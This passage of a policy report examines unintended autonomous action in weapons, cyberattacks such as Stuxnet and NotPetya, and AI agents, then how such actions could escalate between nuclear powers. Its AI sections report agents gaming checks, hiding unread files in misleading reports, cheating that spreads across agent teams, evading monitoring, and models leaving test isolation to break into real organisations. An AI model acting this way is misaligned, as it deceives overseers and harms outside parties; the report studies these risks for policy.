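*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) states that people kept the final decision to fire in both Patriot shootdowns. That fits the Tornado shootdown, but not Hawley's account of the F/A-18. In his account, the officer either did not know or had forgotten that his order would cause a launch, which makes the F/A-18 a much clearer case of unintended autonomous action than the Tornado.

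Human decisions still played a large part. The Patriot's designers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. The Army had reduced crew training after the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automation in this way. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

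The most famous example of an omitted instruction is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed its operator because the operator sometimes forbade an attack. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets around the world reported this as a test the Air Force had run. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force said it had conducted no such simulation.

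The story illustrates a real design problem, although it is not evidence of what any drone has done. The imagined drone seems to have an independent aim because it finds a way around its supervisors, but its aim came from designers who rewarded it for destroying sites and forgot to reward obedience. Most current weapons could not find a way around their supervisors, because their software chooses only among a few actions, such as steering towards one of several vehicles.

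### Orders that go out of date

An order that is correct when a commander gives it can be wrong by the time a weapon carries it out. A drone may receive the coordinates of a command post, lose its radio link to jamming, and attack after the two sides have agreed to a ceasefire or after a hospital has moved into the building.

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone should do when it loses its link to its commander. If it turns back, an opponent can stop every attack by jamming the link. If it continues, the commander can no longer cancel the attack. Armed forces that expect heavy jamming therefore have good reason to choose the more dangerous option of continuing, as Russia did with the Geran-4 drone.

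Even a drone's program for returning home can fail. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unarmed US Navy helicopter drone, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to its airfield, and it flew into the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators regained control after about half an hour and landed it. In September 2009 an American crew lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and a US Air Force jet shot it down before it could leave the country. Both drones flew where no commander had sent them, though neither attacked anything.

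### Systems that react to each other

Two automated systems can each work as designed and still cause harm together. In the best-documented example, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, then recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down.

According to the official report excerpted by TraderPlanet, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. The contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have managed the sale personally but chose an algorithm. The algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

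High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume without bringing in lasting buyers, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, it would sell 1,800 in the next. If the other programs raised the volume to 60,000, it would sell 5,400 and drive the price down further. The disruption spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, including some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

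People chose the algorithm, wrote the other programs and connected them to a market where traders were already nervous. The British trader Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty to placing large orders he intended to cancel, although experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

Radar-hunting drones and automated air defences could form a similar loop. Suppose an air-defence network switches on a reserve radar whenever it detects a drone, and the drones attack any radar that switches on. Each new radar attracts more drones, which cause the network to switch on more radars. Eventually the network may expose an early-warning radar that neither government wanted in the battle. Horowitz and colleagues call this "tight coupling", meaning that one action leads directly to the next with little time for people to intervene.

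Financial markets can limit the damage from an automated failure in ways that opposing armed forces cannot. All the E-Mini traders used the same exchange, whose computers paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Opposing armed forces have no shared system that can pause the fighting, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

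### Deception and takeover

An opponent can deliberately cause an unintended action. In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone in New Mexico. The signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so its autopilot, which was working correctly, brought it down towards the desert until a safety pilot took over.

Deception of this kind has become common in war. In late 2024 dozens of Russian Shahed drones flew into Belarus, Russia's ally, many apparently because Ukrainian spoofing had sent them off course. Russia had not ordered any of them there, and Ukraine could not control exactly where they would crash. Spoofing can therefore cause a result neither side chose, such as a drone hitting a third country.

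AI gives an opponent more ways to deceive a weapon. Horowitz and colleagues describe two. An opponent can show a neural network an image with small changes designed to make it misidentify the object with high confidence, or tamper with the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing long before anyone launches the weapon. Taking full control of the weapon is harder, because the opponent usually has to forge commands that the weapon will accept as genuine.

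### Stuxnet

Malicious code can spread beyond its target because attackers often design it to copy itself. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iran's centrifuges, is the classic case. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had recorded about 100,000 infected computers, only about 60% of them in Iran. It traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

Participants in the joint American and Israeli programme told the journalist David Sanger that Stuxnet's wider spread was a mistake. Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) attributes the spread to a programming error that let the code escape from the Natanz enrichment plant. Time's *Obama, Israel Behind Stuxnet Worm and Accelerated Iran Cyberattacks* adds that Israeli engineers allegedly introduced the error. An Iranian engineer's computer picked up the code at the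 plant and later connected to the internet. Sanger told WGBH (2012) that the worm "did not detect that its environment had changed".

Symantec's analysis suggests that Stuxnet's spread was at least partly a design choice. The computers that program centrifuge controllers are rarely connected to the internet, so the attackers gave Stuxnet several ways to copy itself, including through USB sticks. Symantec thought they might have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the target. It later found an older version that spread only through the project files of one Siemens program, so the developers had made later versions more aggressive. The extent of the spread may still have been a mistake, if the developers wanted the code to spread inside Iranian networks but underestimated how far it would go.

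Stuxnet spread beyond its intended target but did little physical harm elsewhere, because it was built to sabotage only equipment that matched that target. The escape mainly exposed the operation. American and Israeli officials discussed the escape with President Obama, who decided to speed up the attacks anyway.

### NotPetya

NotPetya had no comparable limit. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* describes how Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program. The hackers hid NotPetya in a routine software update on 22 June 2017 and activated it on 27 June. It copied itself from machine to machine and destroyed the data on each one. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files.

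The code disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and reached organisations in 65 countries, including Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. Two American hospitals lost their most important computer systems for about a week, according to *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, the U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 announcement of charges against alleged members of the group.

People wrote, planted and activated NotPetya, so the attack on Ukraine was deliberate. Only the wider spread may have been unintended. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which leaves open whether the hackers wanted foreign victims or did not care. Some analysts think Russia meant to warn foreign companies against doing business in Ukraine. Maschmeyer thinks the hackers lost control. The damage to Rosneft supports this view, as does a forensic analysis that found the hackers had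 underestimated how fast the code would spread.

In their next operation, BadRabbit, the hackers made the damage reversible and required victims to click on a fake update before the code would install. This version took 12 months to develop instead of six and hit only about 200 targets. Maschmeyer concludes that cyber attackers have to give up some speed and intensity to gain control. A government in a hurry during a war would be tempted to give up control instead.

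The Irregular Warfare Initiative argues that fears of such spillover are exaggerated. It puts NotPetya's worldwide cost at $10 billion and Russia's loss at perhaps $245 million, too little to change Russian policy. The Russian figure depends on several guesses, including the number of Russian victims, but even triple that loss would be small for Russia's economy. But financial cost is a poor measure of strategic danger, because a few infected computers in a nuclear warning centre might cause alarm even if they cost almost nothing to replace.

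### Rare failures in large numbers

Even a very reliable component will eventually fail if armed forces use it often enough. Suppose that one mission in 10,000 goes out of bounds, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in 10,000 missions is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The average number of failures is one, but there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. Owl Insight counted about 6,400 Russian long-range drones launched at Ukraine in November 2026. At the same invented failure rate, a campaign of that size would have a 47% chance each month of at least one failure.

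The Patriot shootdowns followed this pattern. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during the main fighting in Iraq, with about 60 Patriot batteries in the area. The batteries could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny chance of error each time could lead to a shootdown. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. But they engaged only nine real missiles, so friendly aircraft made up 18% of all engagements, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

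The 63% figure holds only if the failures are independent, but shared software can make them happen at the same time. Horowitz and colleagues report that in 2007 eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line and all lost their navigation, some communications and part of their fuel systems. The aircraft had the same software fault, and the crossing triggered it in all of them at once.

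Suppose a force again flies 10,000 missions, this time at 100 a day for 100 days. Each day there is a one in 10,000 chance that some unusual condition, such as a corrupted map update, will make every weapon fail. The average number of failures over the campaign is still one, but the chance of any failure falls from 63% to about 1%. If a failure does happen, all 100 weapons used that day go astray.

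Simultaneous failures are harder to prepare for than isolated ones. If one drone strays every few months, the force can investigate and repair the fault. A fault shared by many weapons may give no warning until it sends 100 missiles to the wrong places, and the opponent would find it hard to believe that this was an accident.

### One missile strike and one cyberattack

Most real operations are exposed to several of these causes at once. In one invented example, aircraft launch 20 cruise missiles at air-defence radars 1,000 kilometres away, together with drones that search for any radars the missiles miss. In a second invented example, hackers plant code in a software update to shut down the fuel depots that supply an opponent's army.

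| Cause | Missile strike | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | A missile's software labels an early-warning radar as an air-defence radar | The code mistakes a hospital's fuel controller for one at a depot |
| Omission | The drones' orders cover "all active radars" and make no exception for nuclear warning | The code shuts down every matching controller, including those for emergency generators |
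| Stale orders | The missiles attack after a ceasefire | A timer starts the shutdown after a ceasefire |
| Interaction | The drones cause the defence to switch on more radars, which become new targets | The defender's software isolates a network, and the code responds to the lost connection by deleting data early |
| Deception or takeover | Spoofing sends a drone across a neutral country's border | The defender captures the code and alters its commands |
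| Spread | Not a risk for the missiles themselves, though one corrupted target file could reach all 20 | A contractor's laptop carries the code into another country |

A recall order could prevent some of these outcomes, but only if it arrives in time. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missiles take about 67 minutes to reach their targets. Suppose jamming cuts their data links 150 kilometres from the targets, at minute 57, and an order takes 15 minutes to get from the head of government to the missiles. The head of government must then give the order by minute 42. A leader who agrees to a ceasefire at minute 45 is too late to cancel the strike, even though the missiles will fly for another 22 minutes.

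With the same 15-minute delay, nobody could recall a ballistic missile that arrives in ten minutes. Recall also can't prevent a mistake made near the end of the flight. If a cruise missile selects the wrong radar 30 seconds before impact, its commanders will probably not learn of the error until after it hits.

Commanders may have days to cancel an attack with malicious code before it is activated, but almost no time to stop it afterwards. The NotPetya attackers had five days between planting the code and activating it. Once code starts to copy itself, a stop order has to reach every copy. If the number doubles every ten minutes, one copy becomes 4,096 after two hours. A stop order that reaches 95% of them leaves about 205, and these could produce more than 4,096 again within 45 minutes if enough vulnerable computers remain. Some copies may also be on machines with no outside connection.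 According to Symantec, Stuxnet's developers built all the sabotage functions into the code because they could not expect to send commands to the computers that mattered most.

### People under stress and older weapons

Defenders of autonomy reply that people also make terrible mistakes, especially when frightened or tired. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's computer system had recorded the aircraft climbing. Software that followed a fixed rule about altitude would not have made that error.

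Automation also lets people do things they could not do by hand. Hawley criticizes the Patriot but accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm crews who had to control every interception. In 2003 Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged at least eight of the engagements successful.

The argument holds best when designers can predict nearly everything the system will encounter. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based automation often improves reliability in predictable settings, as it does in airliner autopilots, but often performs poorly in new situations. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open sea has a fairly simple task, but the Patriots in Iraq had to find nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights. Identical software will also make the same mistake about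 the same signal in every launcher, whereas one exhausted officer may misread a screen that the next officer would read correctly.

Another reply is that armed forces have for more than 80 years used weapons that choose what to hit after release. In 1943 Germany introduced a torpedo that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. It could also turn towards the submarine that had fired it, so crews had orders to dive or go silent after launch. In the 1982 Falklands War, Argentine pilots fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. Decoys apparently drew the missiles away from the warships, and the missiles hit the merchant ship Atlantic Conveyor, killing 12 people. Governments continued to buy homing weapons despite such accidents.

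The comparison is fair for a modern missile that searches a small area for a short time. Suppose an older missile's seeker searches ten square kilometres for one minute, while a drone searches 500 square kilometres for two hours. The drone covers 50 times the area for 120 times as long, so it has roughly 6,000 times as much opportunity to find something its commander did not expect. An officer who launches the drone over a region with towns, airports and early-warning radars knows less about what it could hit than one who fires a torpedo at a lone warship in the open ocean, where there is little else to hit.

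## What tests of AI agents show about departures from instructions

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a messaging system. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as "find out why the depot's network keeps failing". The model writes a plan, runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next step, and it may continue for hours before reporting back. A missile's seeker, by contrast, only picks an object and steers towards it.

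Agents are much harder to test than seekers. A seeker that picks one of five vehicles has five possible outcomes, but an agent that chooses among ten commands at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences. An agent's goal is also vaguer. An officer who wants an agent to repair a depot's network assumes that it will not shut down a neighbouring unit's computers to do so, but the agent has to infer that limit.

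The military uses of AI agents that governments have disclosed are mainly in cyber work, planning and analysis. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a contest in which AI systems found and repaired software flaws without human help. Earlier that year the Pentagon hired Scale AI for Thunderforge, a project to use agents in campaign planning for American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. It also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop agents. The Maven targeting system already uses commercial models. A cyber agent can attack a network by running a command, without needing an officer to act on its advice as a planning agent does.

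### How often single agents break rules

An agent is "reward hacking" when it passes a task's checks but violates the task's purpose. Most researchers also call this cheating, a term that refers to the broken rule, regardless of motive.

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

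OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The four open-weight models, which a military could download and run on its own closed network, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

The order at the top of the ranking is uncertain. If each model had 125 runs (25 scenarios, five times each), a rate of 0.8% represents a single run. A model with a true rate of 3% would do at least that well about one time in nine. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, so an armed force's choice of model matters a great deal.

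A low score on ordinary tasks may not carry over to cyber operations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line as the one with the lowest score. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes unauthorised attacks on outside suppliers, the route used in the NotPetya attack. The model attempted them more often than two older OpenAI models did. The testers simulated every action and had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result does not show how often the public product would attempt these attacks.

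In an earlier study of five models on cyber tests, AISI counted an agent as cheating if it left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models cheated without being prompted to. When the researchers asked them afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

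Clearer instructions reduce violations by AI agents but do not eliminate them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. Some cheating also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test. An officer who writes the rules of engagement into an agent's instructions should expect fewer violations overall, but also some that the rules did not anticipate.

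Agents can also leave work undone and conceal it, which matters more for intelligence analysis. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs the agent did not open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. More than half of all reports were misleading about what the agent had read. In the runs with misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. An agent that skipped files in this way could miss a note like the one about the school in Minab, and the officer reading its summary would not know that it had left files unread.

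### What changes in a team

Organisations increasingly run many agents together, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked the code contained a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish. Cheating included, for example, writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

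Some agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which in most conditions was labeled "accepted" or "rejected". The table gives results from several of the experiments, all of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, after reading that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| The record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
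| The same cheat, with a note that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| The record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer has almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

A single sentence about how the system accepts work produced much of the cheating, before any agent had seen a bad example. Vaid attributes this to the agents treating acceptance as permission. That fits the effect of the labels, but it does not explain why a third of the agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. The agents also learned a method from the record, which contained the only working way to pass an impossible test.

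In another experiment, Vaid placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

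About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on one model, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that in another team's study, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The safer conclusion is that a shared record can make agents' failures cluster, as shared software does in missiles, and that how much they cluster depends on the model and the task.

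Teams can also fail when no agent breaks a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

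The two goals conflicted. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average cost to $1,445. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than five for the remaining two.

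Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and noticed fewer of the patients it would harm. When they noticed, they were less likely to fix the fault, because it lay outside their assigned part. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. However, another AI model labelled the behaviours from transcripts, and it knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels.

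On a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the explanation held consistently for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at three points. A commander could not predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and give every agent a written safety specification. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. A military staff divides its work much as these agents did. If one agent finds radars, another matches weapons to them and a third schedules the strikes, each may do its part correctly while none checks whether the target list includes an early-warning radar.

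### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 agents went beyond the limits of security tests and attacked real organisations. OpenAI describes the best-known case in its technical report. In July, during internal tests of cyber skills, its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

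According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, where they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete the evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April and explains that the models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player looks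 for hidden information on another computer.

Anthropic's staff believed the test environment had no internet access. SecurityBrief reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left the connection open. The models then treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Two of the affected organisations did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

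SecurityWeek describes a fourth Anthropic incident, in which 87% of the model's recorded reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise. Only 1% raised the possibility that the systems belonged to an outsider.

OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, while Anthropic's went through an opening that people had left by mistake and misjudged what was on the other side. Neither company's account depends on the agents having aims of their own. The agents were pursuing the goal people had given them, by means those people would have forbidden. If a military cyber unit had been running them, these incidents would have counted as unintended autonomous action, and the owners of the systems might have taken them for deliberate attacks.

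Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, which does not show that the risk is negligible, because many of those runs may have given the model no reason to look outside the exercise. The delay in finding the incidents is also a concern, because in a crisis a government would need to know within minutes that its own agent had attacked someone. OpenAI's response includes more monitoring of its models' written reasoning, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

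### Do the results carry over to weapons?

The results probably apply best to cyber agents. Armed forces use models from the same companies and can give them equally broad goals. A unit told to "cut the enemy's fuel supply" has a deadline, may run many agents at once and will reward the ones that produce results. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also did what a cyber weapon is supposed to do, but they chose the wrong target.

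Military versions of AI agents might have fewer restraints, since a filter that blocks attacks would make a cyber weapon useless. Tests without safeguards are therefore especially relevant. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes such a test on a realistic company network in which the designers had planted no way in. Both models solved it, so a cyber agent that departs from its instructions can do real damage.

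Sceptics can reply that researchers build many of these tests to tempt the agent. Vaid made honest success impossible, and Srinivasan and colleagues gave their teams goals that no software could meet. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% and severely misrepresented success in about 2%, possibly with some overlap. These rates are well below those in most of the tests, but each still amounts to about 170 sessions.

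Armed forces can also give their agents narrow permissions. An agent that can only read reports and draft a plan cannot fire anything, and its mistakes have no effect unless an officer acts on them. Narrow permissions therefore offer strong protection in planning and analysis, provided that the officer checks the work. They offer less in cyber operations, because an agent that must find its own way through an opponent's network needs broad permissions, and the OpenAI case shows that isolation can fail. The test results barely apply to a missile seeker, which has no tools, no teammates' messages to read and no broad goal to interpret.

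Armed forces do not appear to have published any data on how often their agents exceed their orders. To settle the question, investigators would need the number of serious out-of-bounds actions per 10,000 operations, both for agents with real military permissions doing ordinary work and for human staff under the same orders. They could collect part of this data from the logs of systems in use, as Zhang did with coding agents, and the rest from exercises on copies of military networks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into tasks so that software can count violations automatically, and an exercise could include forbidden systems in the same way.

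Such a study would have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that an agent acts outside its limits less than once in 10,000 operations, testers would need about 30,000 independent operations without a violation. With 125 violation-free operations, they could rule out only rates above about 2.4%. Agents that read each other's work are not independent, so testers would have to count teams instead of individual agents, which would make the study even larger.

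## How an unintended action could escalate

A drone that attacks the wrong radar, or a cyber agent that breaks into the wrong network, may do little damage by itself. The greater danger is the victim's response. No unintended autonomous action is publicly known to have started a conflict between nuclear powers, so the evidence comes from similar accidents, theory and war games.

### From the strike to the response

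Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war. One sends drones to destroy the other's air-defence radars, and the software in one drone selects an early-warning radar instead. This is less alarming if other radars and satellites cover the same region, because the victim then loses little coverage. But if a shared software fault sends ten drones to several early-warning radars, the attack will look deliberate.

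The victim will detect an explosion at once, but an intrusion into a network can stay hidden for weeks. Staff who discover it during a crisis may take it for the start of an attack. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) warns that a government could also mistake code that only collects intelligence for code meant to do damage. If a drone does something its commanders did not intend, they cannot explain the action or recall the other drones until they learn what happened.

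An attack is harder to attribute when allies or neighbours are involved than when only one enemy is firing. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian barrage against Ukraine. Some early reports blamed Russia, but within about a day Poland and NATO concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Wan notes that Russia might have concluded that Western governments were involved in Ukraine's Spider's Web attack on Russian bombers, although Ukraine had reportedly not told them about it beforehand.

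The victim's leaders then have to infer the attack's purpose. Acton, Li and Zhao write that officials in China and Russia do not generally regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, which makes them more likely to assume the worst about an ambiguous event. Rivals also understand deterrence differently. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that Russia relies more than Western states on coercive signals and early escalation, and that AI systems built on one side's assumptions could misread the other's signals even while working as designed. Her argument is conceptual and is not based on evidence about systems in use.

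A government that fears for its nuclear forces may move mobile missiles out of their garrisons or put bombers on alert, and an opponent may mistake these protective steps for preparations to attack. Such mistakes are less likely when leaders have time to check. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for verifying a nuclear attack and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and says that hypersonic weapons could cut it to less than ten. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have little time even without hypersonic weapons. Leaders also need time to reconsider, because they tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard them.

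### A satellite with two jobs

James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, developed the best-known account of how entanglement could cause such a misreading. *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (Acton, 2018) uses the example of American early-warning satellites, which watch for nuclear attacks on the United States and also alert the defences that protect American forces and allies from conventional ballistic missiles.

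Suppose those defences are stopping most of China's conventional missiles in a regional war. China could attack the satellites so that more of its missiles get through. American leaders would see that someone was blinding the system that warns them of nuclear attack, but they could not tell from the damage whether China meant to weaken the missile defences or the nuclear warning.

Acton and his co-authors describe three ways in which attacks like this could lead to escalation:

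- *Misinterpreted warning*: the victim wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is about to follow.
- *The damage-limitation window*: the victim does not expect an immediate nuclear attack, but it fears losing the sensors it would need to find and destroy enemy missiles if the war turned nuclear later. It therefore feels pressure to act while it still can.
- *Crisis instability*: the victim fears that the attack is the start of an attempt to disarm it, and considers using its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

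They consider the first two most relevant to attacks on the United States, which has less reason to fear a disarming strike, and the third most relevant to attacks on China or Russia.

In 2018 Acton expected the United States to depend on six satellites for warning and four for communicating with its nuclear forces. The country has since begun launching larger numbers of small tracking satellites, which should reduce that dependence. American hypersonic gliders could increase the danger. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) explains that early-warning radars would mostly fail to detect gliders, so Russia and perhaps China would need their warning satellites to detect them. This would give the United States a new reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war.

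An autonomous component could set off the same sequence even if both governments had decided to leave the satellites alone. A cyber agent ordered to disable a regional missile defence system might trace the system's data back to a satellite ground station and shut the station down. Although this would follow the agent's instructions, a human officer would probably have recognised that the station was off limits.

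Acton calls a nuclear response to an attack on satellites that killed no one "utterly disproportionate." A limited response is more likely, such as an American strike on anti-satellite weapons deep inside China. That strike could then make Chinese leaders fear for their own nuclear forces.

One case suggests that governments can tolerate more than the theory implies. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged an early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia. American officials were worried, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to expect a nuclear attack to follow. An American drone hitting the same radar would test Russia's restraint much more.

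### Nuclear or conventional warheads

Dual-capable missiles such as China's DF-26 create uncertainty before launch and in flight. Some other Chinese missiles have nuclear and conventional variants that look alike, so American forces could destroy a nuclear missile they believed was conventional.

Once a missile is in flight, the defender may not know whether it is nuclear. If a faulty drone swarm prompted China to fire one conventional DF-26 at Guam, American officers would have to decide whether to wait for the impact to find out what it was carrying. Waiting carries little risk if they expect one warhead and their own forces can survive it. Waiting is much more frightening if dozens of missiles are approaching nuclear bases.

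### Would anyone believe it was the machine?

The government that launched the stray drone could tell its opponent that software had chosen the target, but a government that had attacked the radar on purpose could say the same. To be believed, the government that made the mistake would probably have to take a step that weakened its own position, such as grounding every drone of that type or handing over the drone's data. The data would be persuasive, but it might also reveal how the software selects targets and how to deceive it.

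If an American weapon struck a Russian warning radar without a human decision, the United States would have to convince Russia that the strike was unintended. American assurances that humans always make the final decision could make that explanation harder to believe, because the United States would be saying the assurance had failed just when it had a motive to say so. Even if Russia believed the explanation, it would have reason to worry that the same software might attack another radar an hour later.

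A believable explanation is therefore most useful when it comes quickly and the attacks stop. This requires commanders to know what their own weapons have done and to have a channel, such as a hotline, that still works during the war.

### A threshold for striking first

The simple model of crisis stability shows why the same mistake could be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. If being struck first costs L1, striking first costs L2 and peace costs nothing, a government prefers to strike when *p*, its estimate of the chance of an imminent attack, satisfies:

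p > L2 / L1

Suppose striking first would lead to a loss of 90, because the opponent would retaliate. If the government's forces are well protected, the loss from being struck first (L1) is 100, and the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. If its forces become more vulnerable and L1 rises to 150, the threshold falls to 0.6.

An unordered strike raises *p*. Suppose that an opponent preparing a nuclear attack would hit an early-warning radar 80% of the time, and that an opponent with no such plan would hit one 10% of the time, by mistake or for conventional reasons. If leaders put the chance of an imminent attack at 20% before the strike, Bayes' rule raises their estimate to 67%:

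(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67

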